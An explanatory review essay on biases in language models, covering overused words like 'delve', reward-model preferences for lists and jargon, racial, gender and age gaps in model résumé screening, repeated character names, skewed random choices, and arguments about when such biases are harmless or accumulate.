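The best-known case of word overuse is "delve". In PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, the form "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words of abstracts in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for words whose use had risen sharply over those years without an obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron". They kept the 21 that GPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers.

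They then searched for these words in Wikipedia, news and scientific preprints, which are kinds of text that developers probably use for pre-training. All 21 were much more common in the model's abstracts than in any of these collections. Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from Nigerian English or another variety spoken by the workers who rate chatbots' answers. Juzek and Ward found no variety in which the words were especially common. However, most of their samples of regional English contained only about a million words. That is too few to say much about "delve", which appeared less than once per million words even in 2020 PubMed abstracts.

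Juzek and Ward found no cause in the likely training data, but they couldn't rule one out because OpenAI has not published what it trained GPT-3.5 on. They suspect that the training data has some influence.

They also compared the base version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, with its chat version. They measured how hard it was for each version to predict the text of abstracts written by humans and by GPT-3.5, with higher scores meaning less predictable text. The base version scored 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on GPT-3.5's, while the chat version scored 1.05 on the human abstracts and 0.89 on GPT-3.5's. This suggests that post-training moved Llama towards GPT-3.5's style, though the measure covers the whole text, not only the 21 words.

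Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. If human feedback had caused the overuse, people should have preferred the abstracts containing those words. They slightly preferred the abstracts without them, although the difference was not statistically significant. They were particularly likely to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because the word was already notorious.

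A year later, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with better methods. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and had both continue the text. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than they appeared in the real second halves.

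For the new rating experiment, the researchers had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts. They paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words that post-training had made more common and one with few. They recruited 400 people to choose between them from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 choices remained. People chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

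Juzek and Ward treat this as a clear preference, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the share differs from zero instead of 50%, the relevant comparison. Based on its figures, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so the result could plausibly be due to chance.

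"Nuanced", which had the largest relative increase, is also a problem for the explanation. When the version with more of the words contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. People may have learned to recognize "nuanced" as a sign of AI writing.

Even if the 52.4% preference is real, it is small compared with the effect it would have to explain. It corresponds to odds of 1.10, which the idealized formula for preference training turns into a factor of about 2.6 when β is 0.1, while "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Repeated rounds of training, a lower β or another stage of post-training could explain the gap. Juzek and Ward set instruction tuning aside because nobody had shown that it causes word overuse, but the goblins in GPT-5.5's supervised examples make it harder to set aside.

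### Lists, bold text and jargon

Researchers have better evidence about formatting because they have changed the preference data and measured the effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, in which a judge had scored one answer higher than the other. They removed the examples that contained lists and trained a reward model on the rest. When they tested the model on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list, it scored the version with the list higher in 51% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference.

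The researchers next trained new reward models with a few extra pairs of answers, in which the better answer always had a list and the worse one never did.

| Extra pairs favouring lists, relative to the original data | Share of tests in which the reward model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

Adding 0.7% of pairs that favoured bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs, and it produced most of the effect. The differences between the last four rows could be chance, since each test used only 200 pairs.

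The imbalance that caused this large skew was bigger than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues had removed the other examples with lists, so the only pairs comparing a list with plain text were the ones they added, and all of those favoured lists. In an ordinary dataset, lists would lose some comparisons, which would weaken the effect. The experiment shows how quickly a reward model can learn a preference when nothing in the data contradicts it.

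The researchers then used four of their reward models to train Llama-3-8B, a language model that already used a lot of lists and bold text. It used more after training with any of the four, including the one trained on data without such formatting. They also compared training methods using the same reward model. Formatting increased more when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when developers collected all the answers in advance. Zhang and colleagues think this is because adding a list is easier than improving an answer's content. So preference data can start a habit like this, and the training method affects how strong it becomes.

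In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such imbalances in real preference data, using 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer had a structured format, such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These figures alone don't show that people like lists or jargon for their own sake, because structured answers might also have been more accurate or complete.

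The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature while changing as little else as possible. They compared the preferences of reward models and language-model judges with those of people. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the training pairs. People shown the rewritten answers also strongly preferred structure, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these cases, so the higher figure does not by itself show that the models greatly exaggerated human preferences.

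Jargon and vagueness are better examples of reward models going wrong. On both, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features, including these two, length and flattery. Adding a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models had come to rely on features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

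The researchers then took answers that people had rejected, rewrote them to include one of the features, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. This reduced disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For structure, where there was little to correct, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The results support the idea that imbalanced training pairs cause such preferences, but they don't prove it, because new data could remove a preference that the old data didn't create.

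Deleting the offending examples can discard too much data. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained lists or bold text from their full dataset, they lost 57% of it, and the resulting reward model performed worse on a standard test. It worked better to keep the data and train the model to score format separately from quality, which cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% with no clear loss of performance.

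### Base models and human style

Goblins, "delve" and lists are individual habits that people notice because they are odd. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compared writing styles more broadly in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave models the first 500 words of contemporary British texts from many genres and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. They used six scales from linguistics that combine counts of features such as pronouns and past-tense verbs. One scale runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing. Because people's style also changes in the course of a text, they judged how far each model departed from the human text against the usual difference between two parts of the same human text.

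The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts. On average, it differed from them about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also came close. Most models wrote in a more informational style than the human writers and spelled out references that the humans had left to the context. The chat version of GPT-3.5 differed from its text-completion version mainly in fiction, and the two wrote news and academic prose in about the same way. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect on style, so sampling does not explain these differences.

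Some of the gap may come from the prompts. Base models continued the text without instructions, but Milička and colleagues had to tell the chat models to continue it in the same style for at least five thousand words. Replacing that short instruction with ChatGPT's long default prompt changed GPT-3.5's style considerably. One exception to the pattern was the text-completion version of GPT-3.5, which ranked second to last at a temperature of zero, though it had some post-training and so is not a true base model.

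The results for Czech fit the data-first view better. None of the base models tested worked properly in Czech. The best performer was a post-trained model, Claude 3 Opus, but its style still differed from human writing nearly as much as that of the worst models in English. Milička and colleagues attribute this partly to the dominance of English in training data. For a language with much less text, the shortage of data seems to harm style more than post-training does.

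### The résumé audit and its reversal

Post-training may also affect decisions about people. Gao and colleagues based their hiring audit on field experiments that send employers fictitious applications under different names. They created four pairs of applicants for nearly every one of 6,007 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in each pair differed only in name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. They ran a similar test for gender on thirteen of the fourteen models.

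| Model | Release | Racial gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No reliable gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 in favour of Black names | 1.85 in favour of women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 in favour of Black names | 0.84 in favour of women |
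| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No reliable gap | 0.53 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No reliable gap | No reliable gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 in favour of Black names | 0.67 in favour of women |

Even GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it advanced only the White-coded name 953 times and only the Black-coded name 443 times. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-coded names and four showed no reliable gap, though two of the nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

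Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for White applicants from its pre-training data, and that post-training pushed later models past neutrality before better methods brought them back towards it. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models, so they inferred the effect of post-training rather than observing it. The later models also differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in their pre-training data, size and design, and the audit included only one model from before 2024. The return to neutrality is uncertain too, since GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names.

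Gao and colleagues also report that the racial and gender gaps are correlated across models, which could mean that one form of post-training shifted both. The correlation calculated from their published gaps is only about 0.31, and it falls to about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the later models, those that shifted more towards Black applicants did not tend to shift more towards women.

A preference for women in hiring decisions did not begin with the models of 2024. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, mostly from 2023, on 120 real résumés: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of Llama 2. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. Most of the models still offered women lower pay, although the gap was under three cents on the dollar with all industries combined.

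### What newer audits add

Comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same model better isolates the effect of post-training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, did this for ten open models released since 2025, including Olmo 3. They gave each model a job advertisement and two applicants and had it choose which one to interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They covered 76 occupations and repeated every comparison 20 times, putting each applicant first in half of the repetitions.

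The clearest change concerned age, which Gao and colleagues had kept the same within each pair. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to choose applicants over 45, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues then tested Olmo's intermediate versions and traced the shift to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. So post-training can change a hiring bias without any human preference judgments or rewards.

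The same stage also most improved Olmo's ability to choose applicants whose skills, degrees and experience matched the job, which makes the age result harder to interpret. A base model that is poor at the task will choose more or less at random, which hides any preference it has. Post-training could have created the bias against older applicants, or it could have made the model consistent enough for an existing bias to show. The same two explanations are possible for belief bias in OLMo and T5, which was small until instruction training and then large.

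Other recent audits suggest that a model may not have a single direction of bias. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés for each of six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate salaries, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

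One of the five was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women by 1.85 points in the interview audit. Acting as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher for men. But besides names and pronouns, the male and female versions also differed in stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When Keita and colleagues separated the descriptions from the names and pronouns for 300 résumés, male-coded descriptions raised GPT-4o-mini's estimates, but names and pronouns did not reliably change them. For three other models acting as ordinary recruiters, a man's name and pronouns raised the estimate even with identical descriptions. An audit that changes only names would miss part of this salary gap.

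The wording of the job advertisement can also affect candidates' scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six models and found that advertisements in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the scores of female candidates. Language that emphasized community and cooperation partly reversed this effect. Advertisements with coded signs of exclusion greatly lowered the scores of non-White candidates.

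Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found no overall effect of caste-associated surnames on the scores that four recent models gave to Indian résumés. Individual scores still varied a lot, so an average gap of zero doesn't mean that names never affect a decision. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and other cases favoured the group that usually faces discrimination. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the differences may reflect instability more than prejudice.

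### Stable associations and changed decisions

Post-training hardly changed OLMo 2's overall stereotype score, but this is consistent with its ability to reverse hiring gaps, because the two tests measure different things. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of ready-made sentences, while a hiring audit tests the model's decisions. Post-training mainly shapes how a model responds to requests, so a model could keep an association and learn to counteract it in certain tasks.

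Suppose, for example, that associations from pre-training raise the log odds of "yes" by 0.08 for a White-coded name, a gain of two percentage points for an applicant with about an even chance. If post-training lowers the log odds for the same name by 0.12 in hiring tasks, the net result is a gap of one point in the other direction. The original association would still be there, and a test that compares sentences about other subjects could find it unchanged. The activation-patching results fit this explanation, since OLMo 2's internal representation of social groups stayed much the same after post-training.

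OLMo 2's overall score hardly changed, but its scores in individual categories changed more and partly offset each other. Its score on race, for example, fell by about three points, though that is not equivalent to a three-point fall in an interview rate.

The two findings may also differ because the models were trained differently. The stable score comes from a small open model, whereas many of the models in the résumé audit are commercial products. Their developers may have trained them specifically to avoid discrimination, or to handle employment questions in a certain way, but they publish too little about their methods for outsiders to check.

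## The case that many biases are harmless

Few people would say that ChatGPT's goblins harmed them. Someone can agree that a model is skewed, and even agree about the cause, without thinking it needs correcting. Danks and London defend this attitude on philosophical grounds. They point out that a system usually has to meet several standards at once, and that meeting one can mean departing from another. So a deviation calls for a response only if it is still objectionable after people have weighed everything at stake.

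Some of their examples are biases that developers should want. An algorithm that allocates health care will affect who is healthy in the future, so its developers might avoid moral bias by introducing a statistical one, training the algorithm on data that shows the population as it should be.

Statisticians also introduce bias to make estimates more accurate. The average squared error of an estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance, which measures how much it fluctuates from sample to sample. Suppose a town's true accident rate is 2 points above the national average, but accidents are so rare that an unbiased estimate of the difference has a variance of 4, and therefore an average squared error of 4. Halving every estimate introduces a bias of −1 but cuts the variance to a quarter, so the error falls to 1 + 1 = 2.

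Danks and London add that people might well judge a minor or innocuous statistical bias to be no problem "for us, given our goals". The phrase doesn't specify whose goals count, and the people affected by a system may not share its owner's goals. Most of their examples are deliberate biases that bring some benefit. Nobody chose the name Elias for its benefits, so the case for leaving it alone has to be that it does little damage or that removing it would take too much effort.

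### Three tests for a broken symmetry

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, think that Danks and London define bias too broadly when they call it deviation from a standard. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a tryout falls short of a sporting one, but nobody would call either biased. Waters and Honenberger prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of bias as the breaking of a symmetry that matters in the context. A biased coin, for example, breaks the symmetry between heads and tails.

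By this definition, a language model has to be biased to work at all, because it relies on some words appearing together more often than others. Waters and Honenberger therefore ask whether a bias represents something inaccurately, treats people unfairly, or departs from a sound process, such as the rules of logic or probability. They argue that when people are right to reject a bias, it is almost always for at least one of these reasons.

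They apply the tests to the associations a model stores between words. If "male" is more closely linked to "prostate" than "female" is, they call the bias acceptable and recommend no action. If "male" is more closely linked to "doctor", they call it unacceptable and suggest retraining the model on different data or using human feedback to counteract the link. Both links treat the sexes differently, but the one with "prostate" reflects anatomy, while the one with "doctor" could put women at a disadvantage.

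The verdict on "doctor" is open to question. In a country where most doctors are men, the link is statistically accurate, so only the fairness test can rule it out, and fairness depends on how people use the model. A historian needs the link to get a realistic hospital scene from 1950, but a hospital must not use it to choose between applicants. Waters and Honenberger recognize this elsewhere when they recommend generally keeping a bias that accurately reflects the world, while preventing it from having unfair effects on decisions.

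A faulty process can be acceptable too. For example, a model might favour the most common answer in its training data over rarer but more accurate ones. If its output is accurate anyway, the habit may do no harm, but developers can use it to decide where to look for errors.

### The lack of a neutral alternative

Every character in a story needs a name or some other label, and every answer has a length and a layout, so a developer who removes one of a model's habits has to replace it with another. Choosing every name with equal probability wouldn't be neutral either, since parents don't choose names that way.

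Danks and London make a similar point about driverless cars. Some people think a car should minimize deaths wherever they occur, and others think it may give its passengers priority, so any design will look biased to somebody. Waters and Honenberger think some general outlook is probably unavoidable in a model too. A model trained mainly on English text may lean towards individualist and Western views. They recommend documenting this leaning and keeping it in mind when using the model.

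Even people who agree that a system should be fair may have to choose between measures of fairness. Suppose a test screens for a condition that affects 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, it detects 80% of the people who have the condition, and 80% of its positive results are correct. The first group then has 400 correct positives and 100 false ones, and the second has 160 and 40. Among people without the condition, the false positive rate is 20% in the first group (100 of 500) and 5% in the second (40 of 800). Developers can't equalize all three measures if the test is imperfect and the condition is more common in one group than the other.

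*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* places the burden of argument on critics who call an algorithm biased. In policy and advocacy, that charge is often a demand that others correct the algorithm, compensate people or restrict its use. Such moral demands need a public justification, and the paper objects to imposing egalitarian accounts of bias on others without one. This is a good reason to identify the harm a skew causes as well as the skew itself. But an applicant screened out by a model could just as reasonably ask the employer to justify using it.

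The lack of a neutral option is also a weaker argument for harmlessness than it may seem. Every character needs a name, but that doesn't explain why so many have the same one. Waters and Honenberger themselves warn against excusing a particular bias on the grounds that bias is inevitable and often good.

### Repeated names and the cost of banning them

Character names are a good test of the view that many biases are harmless, because the skew is very large and the harm is hard to find. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each based on five simple pictures. With ordinary instructions, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters on average.

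They measured repetition as the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i appears cᵢ times among N characters, this chance is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

The average was 7.3%. Six characters form 15 pairs, so at that rate a reader who had met six of a model's characters could expect about one match (15 × 0.073 = 1.1). Many of the stories name only one character or none, so meeting six might take four or five stories.

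The most common names in the generated stories also displace the names real people have. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French register. None of the most common names in the English stories was among the 100 most popular in the American register.

Someone who reads a single story sees none of this. Three readers compared ordinary stories with stories from a method that prevents repetition, without knowing which was which. They found the names more natural in the varied stories in six of the eight pairs on which a majority had a preference, but the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Both results could easily be due to chance, and one of the readers was the study's first author. The habit did cause an obvious fault in some single stories, since 4.3% of ordinary stories with at least two named characters used the same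 first name twice.

The simplest correction is to give each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and tell it not to use them. This reduced the average chance of a match to about 1.6%, but it also reduced the use of ordinary names that were not on the list. The table shows the percentage of characters whose first names appear in an official register for the language. The registers differ in coverage, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

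| Language | Ordinary instructions | List of banned names | Names tracked across stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.2% | 20.2% | 43.7% |
| Spanish | 65.0% | 26.8% | 53.8% |
| French | 75.7% | 41.3% | 68.6% |
| German | 42.7% | 8.7% | 41.9% |

Giving a model a list of names to avoid can lead to overcorrection. Google's Gemma replaced its most common name, Tiber, with Hemlock. Llama 3.3 normally gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories, but with the list it named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. This made the original problem worse, raising Llama's chance of a match from 2.8% to 8.1%.

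The last column of the table shows a more careful method. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names, and a program rejects any set with a name that has become too common. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4% and kept more of the real names, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens. It also overcorrected, making names repeat less often than they do in human fiction.

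Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on what the stories are for. A parent who wants one bedtime story has little reason to pay three times as much for a less common name. A publisher who needs 200 stories for a reading course has more reason to, because the same children will see the same names repeatedly. The repetition would matter even more if a researcher used the characters as a sample of imaginary patients or voters, since a name often suggests a person's age and background.

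### Random picks among digits and among people

Favouring one side of a coin seems even less harmful than favouring a name. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose at random between equivalent options. They repeated each task 50 times at a temperature of 1, so sampling did not sharpen the models' preferences.

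In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same side on all 50 coin tosses, and GPT-5.1 gave heads on 42. In Chinese, GPT-5.1 was close to fair, with 27 heads. When asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, Claude always gave the same one, and most of the models preferred 3 and 7, whether positive or negative. Most models also preferred option C when all four options were blank.

All of these picks fail Waters and Honenberger's process test, because the user asked for a random choice and didn't get one. That hardly matters if the user is deciding which film to watch, but it does if two teams toss for an advantage and one of them knows which side the model always gives. Claude also kept producing the same four-digit PIN, which would make accounts easier to break into if people used it to protect them.

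Some of the tasks involved people who differed in profession, age or gender. The pattern varied between models, but they tended to favour firefighters, elderly people and young girls. Zheng and colleagues describe these results only briefly and give no percentages, so the size of the skew is unclear.

The same skew in a model's choices can be harmful or harmless, depending on what the choice is for. Suppose four equally qualified people apply for one place on a course, and the organizer asks a model to pick one at random. If the model picks one of them 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, those three each lose a fifth of the 25% chance they were due. The same skew would harm nobody if the model were choosing among four blank boxes, or if the organizer only wanted to know whose photograph to print first in a leaflet.

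### When sameness is a fault

Randomness is only one kind of variation a user might want. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that whether repetitive output is a fault depends on the task. They distinguish eight kinds of task by how answers to the same request could usefully differ.

| Kind of task | Example | Useful difference between answers |
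|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another result |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | Another method, with the same result |
| Open-ended problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another approach |
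| Encyclopedia question | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Other creative elements, such as theme or tone |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | Another view |

A general instruction to be more varied could do harm in some of these cases. Jain and colleagues point out that a model could misrepresent historical events if it varied its answers to a history question in the wrong way. They instead have the model identify the kind of task, then ask it for the kind of variety that suits that task. This increased variety where they wanted it and kept answers consistent elsewhere.

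To check the categories, the researchers had 22 people judge whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Half used the researchers' definitions and half used their own judgement, and the two groups largely agreed. This supports the researchers' account of what counts as a difference. But the participants weren't asked whether a difference was desirable, so the study didn't test the researchers' view of when sameness is a fault, which they support only by argument.

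The table also suggests that replacing an overused name may leave the stories much the same. In creative writing, Jain and colleagues look for differences in elements such as plot, genre and setting, and a story about a lighthouse keeper called Hemlock may have the same plot as one about a keeper called Elias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that changing the names made the stories only slightly less similar overall, and they don't claim to have made the plots more varied. A repeated name may be harmless in itself but still be a sign that the stories are alike in ways readers would mind.

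### Associations that people rate as harmful

Names and coin tosses are hand-picked examples, so they can't show what proportion of a model's biases are harmless. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this. The researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt set one characteristic of the main character, such as a high income, and a situation, such as a job interview, and the model chose everything else. The researchers then looked for characteristics that appeared together unusually often.

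The researchers measured each association by its lift, which is the share of characters with characteristic a who also have characteristic b, divided by the share of all characters who have b. If 60% of a model's elderly characters are retired, compared with 10% of all its characters, the lift is 6. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. This left 1,580 associations, which 247 people in the United Kingdom rated on a five-point scale. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, meaning the typical rater agreed that it reinforced a harmful stereotype.

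Each model produced about 200 benign associations and between 20 and 45 harmful ones. Many of the benign ones were common sense, such as the link between being elderly and being retired. Of the harmful ones, a link between Jewish characters and jobs in finance appeared in 12 of the 23 models, and a link between non-binary characters and the creative industries appeared in all 23.

These results support the permissive view, since roughly 85% of the associations were classified as benign. But "benign" means only that too few raters objected. Each association had about eight raters. If five gave it a 3 and three gave it a 5, the median would be 3 and it would count as benign, even though three people strongly agreed that it was harmful. About 90% of the raters were White, and they may have missed stereotypes that would be obvious in India or Brazil. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore treat their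 count of harmful associations as a minimum.

The proportion also doesn't measure how serious each association is, and two hundred links between old age and retirement don't make up for one that repeats an antisemitic stereotype.

Developers also can't safely rely on the models to judge which associations are harmful. When the same 23 models rated the associations, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with those of the human raters. Compared with people, the models slightly overrated harm in associations about gender and underrated it in those about income, age and religion. Income was also among the characteristics that appeared most often in the harmful associations, so the models underrated the harm in one of the most common types of stereotype they produced.

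### The same rule in an exam hall and a school system

Stinson gives an example in which the bias stays the same and only the use changes. She once supervised an exam for a large mathematics course that had divided its students between halls in alphabetical order, and her hall had the end of the alphabet. About 80 students there had surnames beginning with Z, and all but one were Asian. The rule had separated students by race, but nobody was disadvantaged because the hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others.

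The Toronto school boards used the same rule to organize their online classes, a task Stinson calls "critical." The rule was no more biased there than in the exam hall, but there were too few teachers, so a child's place in the order decided whether they had one.

Whether a bias is harmless therefore depends on how people use the rule or model. The boards' plan might have been harmless if they had hired enough teachers in time, so a use that is safe today can become harmful when circumstances change. Anyone who calls a bias harmless needs to say what people will use the system for and which conditions would have to stay true, such as every room in the exam hall being equally good.

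This seriously limits the permissive view but leaves Danks and London's version largely intact, because they already judge a system by its intended use. In their example, a driverless car trained only in Pittsburgh may be statistically unbiased for driving there but badly biased for driving across the United States. The limit does mean that we can't conclude a model's skew is harmless just because it did no harm in stories. A preference for certain names is trivial when a model invents a lighthouse keeper, but it could be unlawful if it affected which job applicants the model recommended.

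### What OpenAI asks of its models

The developer of a general-purpose model can't know all its uses in advance, so it has to decide what the model should do by default. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, which included default guidance on formatting and on a warm, helpful tone. That version also endorsed "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. OpenAI didn't consider silence neutral, at least on controversial subjects. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes its statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

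OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and taking care. Even-handedness is not itself one of them, although honesty and human agency both affect how a model should handle a disputed question.

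Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revision also dropped most of the rules on style. In their place, models get more general advice about context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new passage explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. This fits the idea that the right style depends on the use, but it doesn't show that OpenAI considers stylistic habits harmless.

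The practical effect may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. Written principles have limited control over style, because a habit such as the goblins can come from a reward that unintentionally favours it.

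## Whether small biases add up

A model can make the same kind of decision about a whole population, and one person can encounter the same bias several times, but people who call a bias minor are usually thinking of a single decision. A small bias can add up in at least four ways.

| How it adds up | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A model passes one group 0.4 percentage points less often, over 10 million screenings per group | 40,000 fewer passes |
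| Stages | A person has a 3% disadvantage at each of eight stages | 78% of the original chance of reaching the end |
| Shared models | Five employers each reject half of all applicants | All five reject the same person 3% of the time if they judge independently, and 50% of the time if they share one model |
| Generations | A skew grows by a tenth each time a model learns from the previous model's output | A skew of 10 points becomes 16 after five generations |

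The sums are simple, but most of them assume that the bias always points the same way and that nothing corrects it.

### Volume

The smallest gap that the résumé audit reported for race in models released since 2024 was about 0.4 percentage points. A gap of that size lowers each person's chance of an interview by the same 0.4 points, however many people the model screens. But if it screens 10 million people in the group, about 40,000 of them lose an interview, while most people get the same answer they would have had anyway.

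A bias also becomes larger relative to chance as the number of decisions grows. Suppose about half of all applicants pass. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of 0.4 percentage points in pass rates means the disadvantaged group gets 0.4 fewer passes on average, while chance typically moves the difference between the groups by about 7. With 10 million in each group, the disadvantaged group loses 40,000 passes to the bias, while chance typically moves the difference by only about 2,200. This happens because the effect of the bias grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but the effect of chance grows only with its square root. The two are equal at about 31,000 applicants per group, so a single employer might never notice a bias that is obvious in the records of a company that screens for hundreds of employers.

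Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained application records from pymetrics, a company whose models judge applicants by how they play online games. The data covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people and 52.5% from Black people. The second rate is 90% of the first, which passes the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators use to decide whether a gap deserves investigation.

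But the rule applies to individual jobs. The researchers found that 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant gap that failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black people's applications. If the models for those jobs had recommended Black applicants as often as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, the figure was 29,320. The true numbers may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. These results support the argument from volume but also show that a modest average can hide large gaps in particular jobs.

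### Successive stages

If a bias lowers a person's chance of passing each stage by 3%, their chance of getting through one stage is 97% of what it would have been without the bias. Their chance of getting through eight is 78% (0.97⁸) of what it would have been, and through 23, about half. Promotion can magnify a bias faster than this, because people compete for fewer places at each level.

In 1996, Martell, Lane and Emrich published an influential simulation of an eight-level company, in which slightly biased performance ratings were enough to produce a shortage of women at the top. Du, Nordell and Joseph built a more detailed version in *Insidious Nonetheless* (2021). Their simulated employees work on projects that succeed or fail at random. A success raises a score for how promotable the employee seems, and a failure lowers it. At each round of promotions, 15% of the employees at every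 level leave at random, and the highest scorers from the level below replace them. Men and women join in equal numbers and perform equally well.

Without bias, every level of the company stayed half female. Du and colleagues then added six biases from earlier research, such as less credit for women's successes and more blame for their failures. The average difference in credit was only 3%, but men came to dominate the upper levels. The few women who reached the top had succeeded on more projects than the men there.

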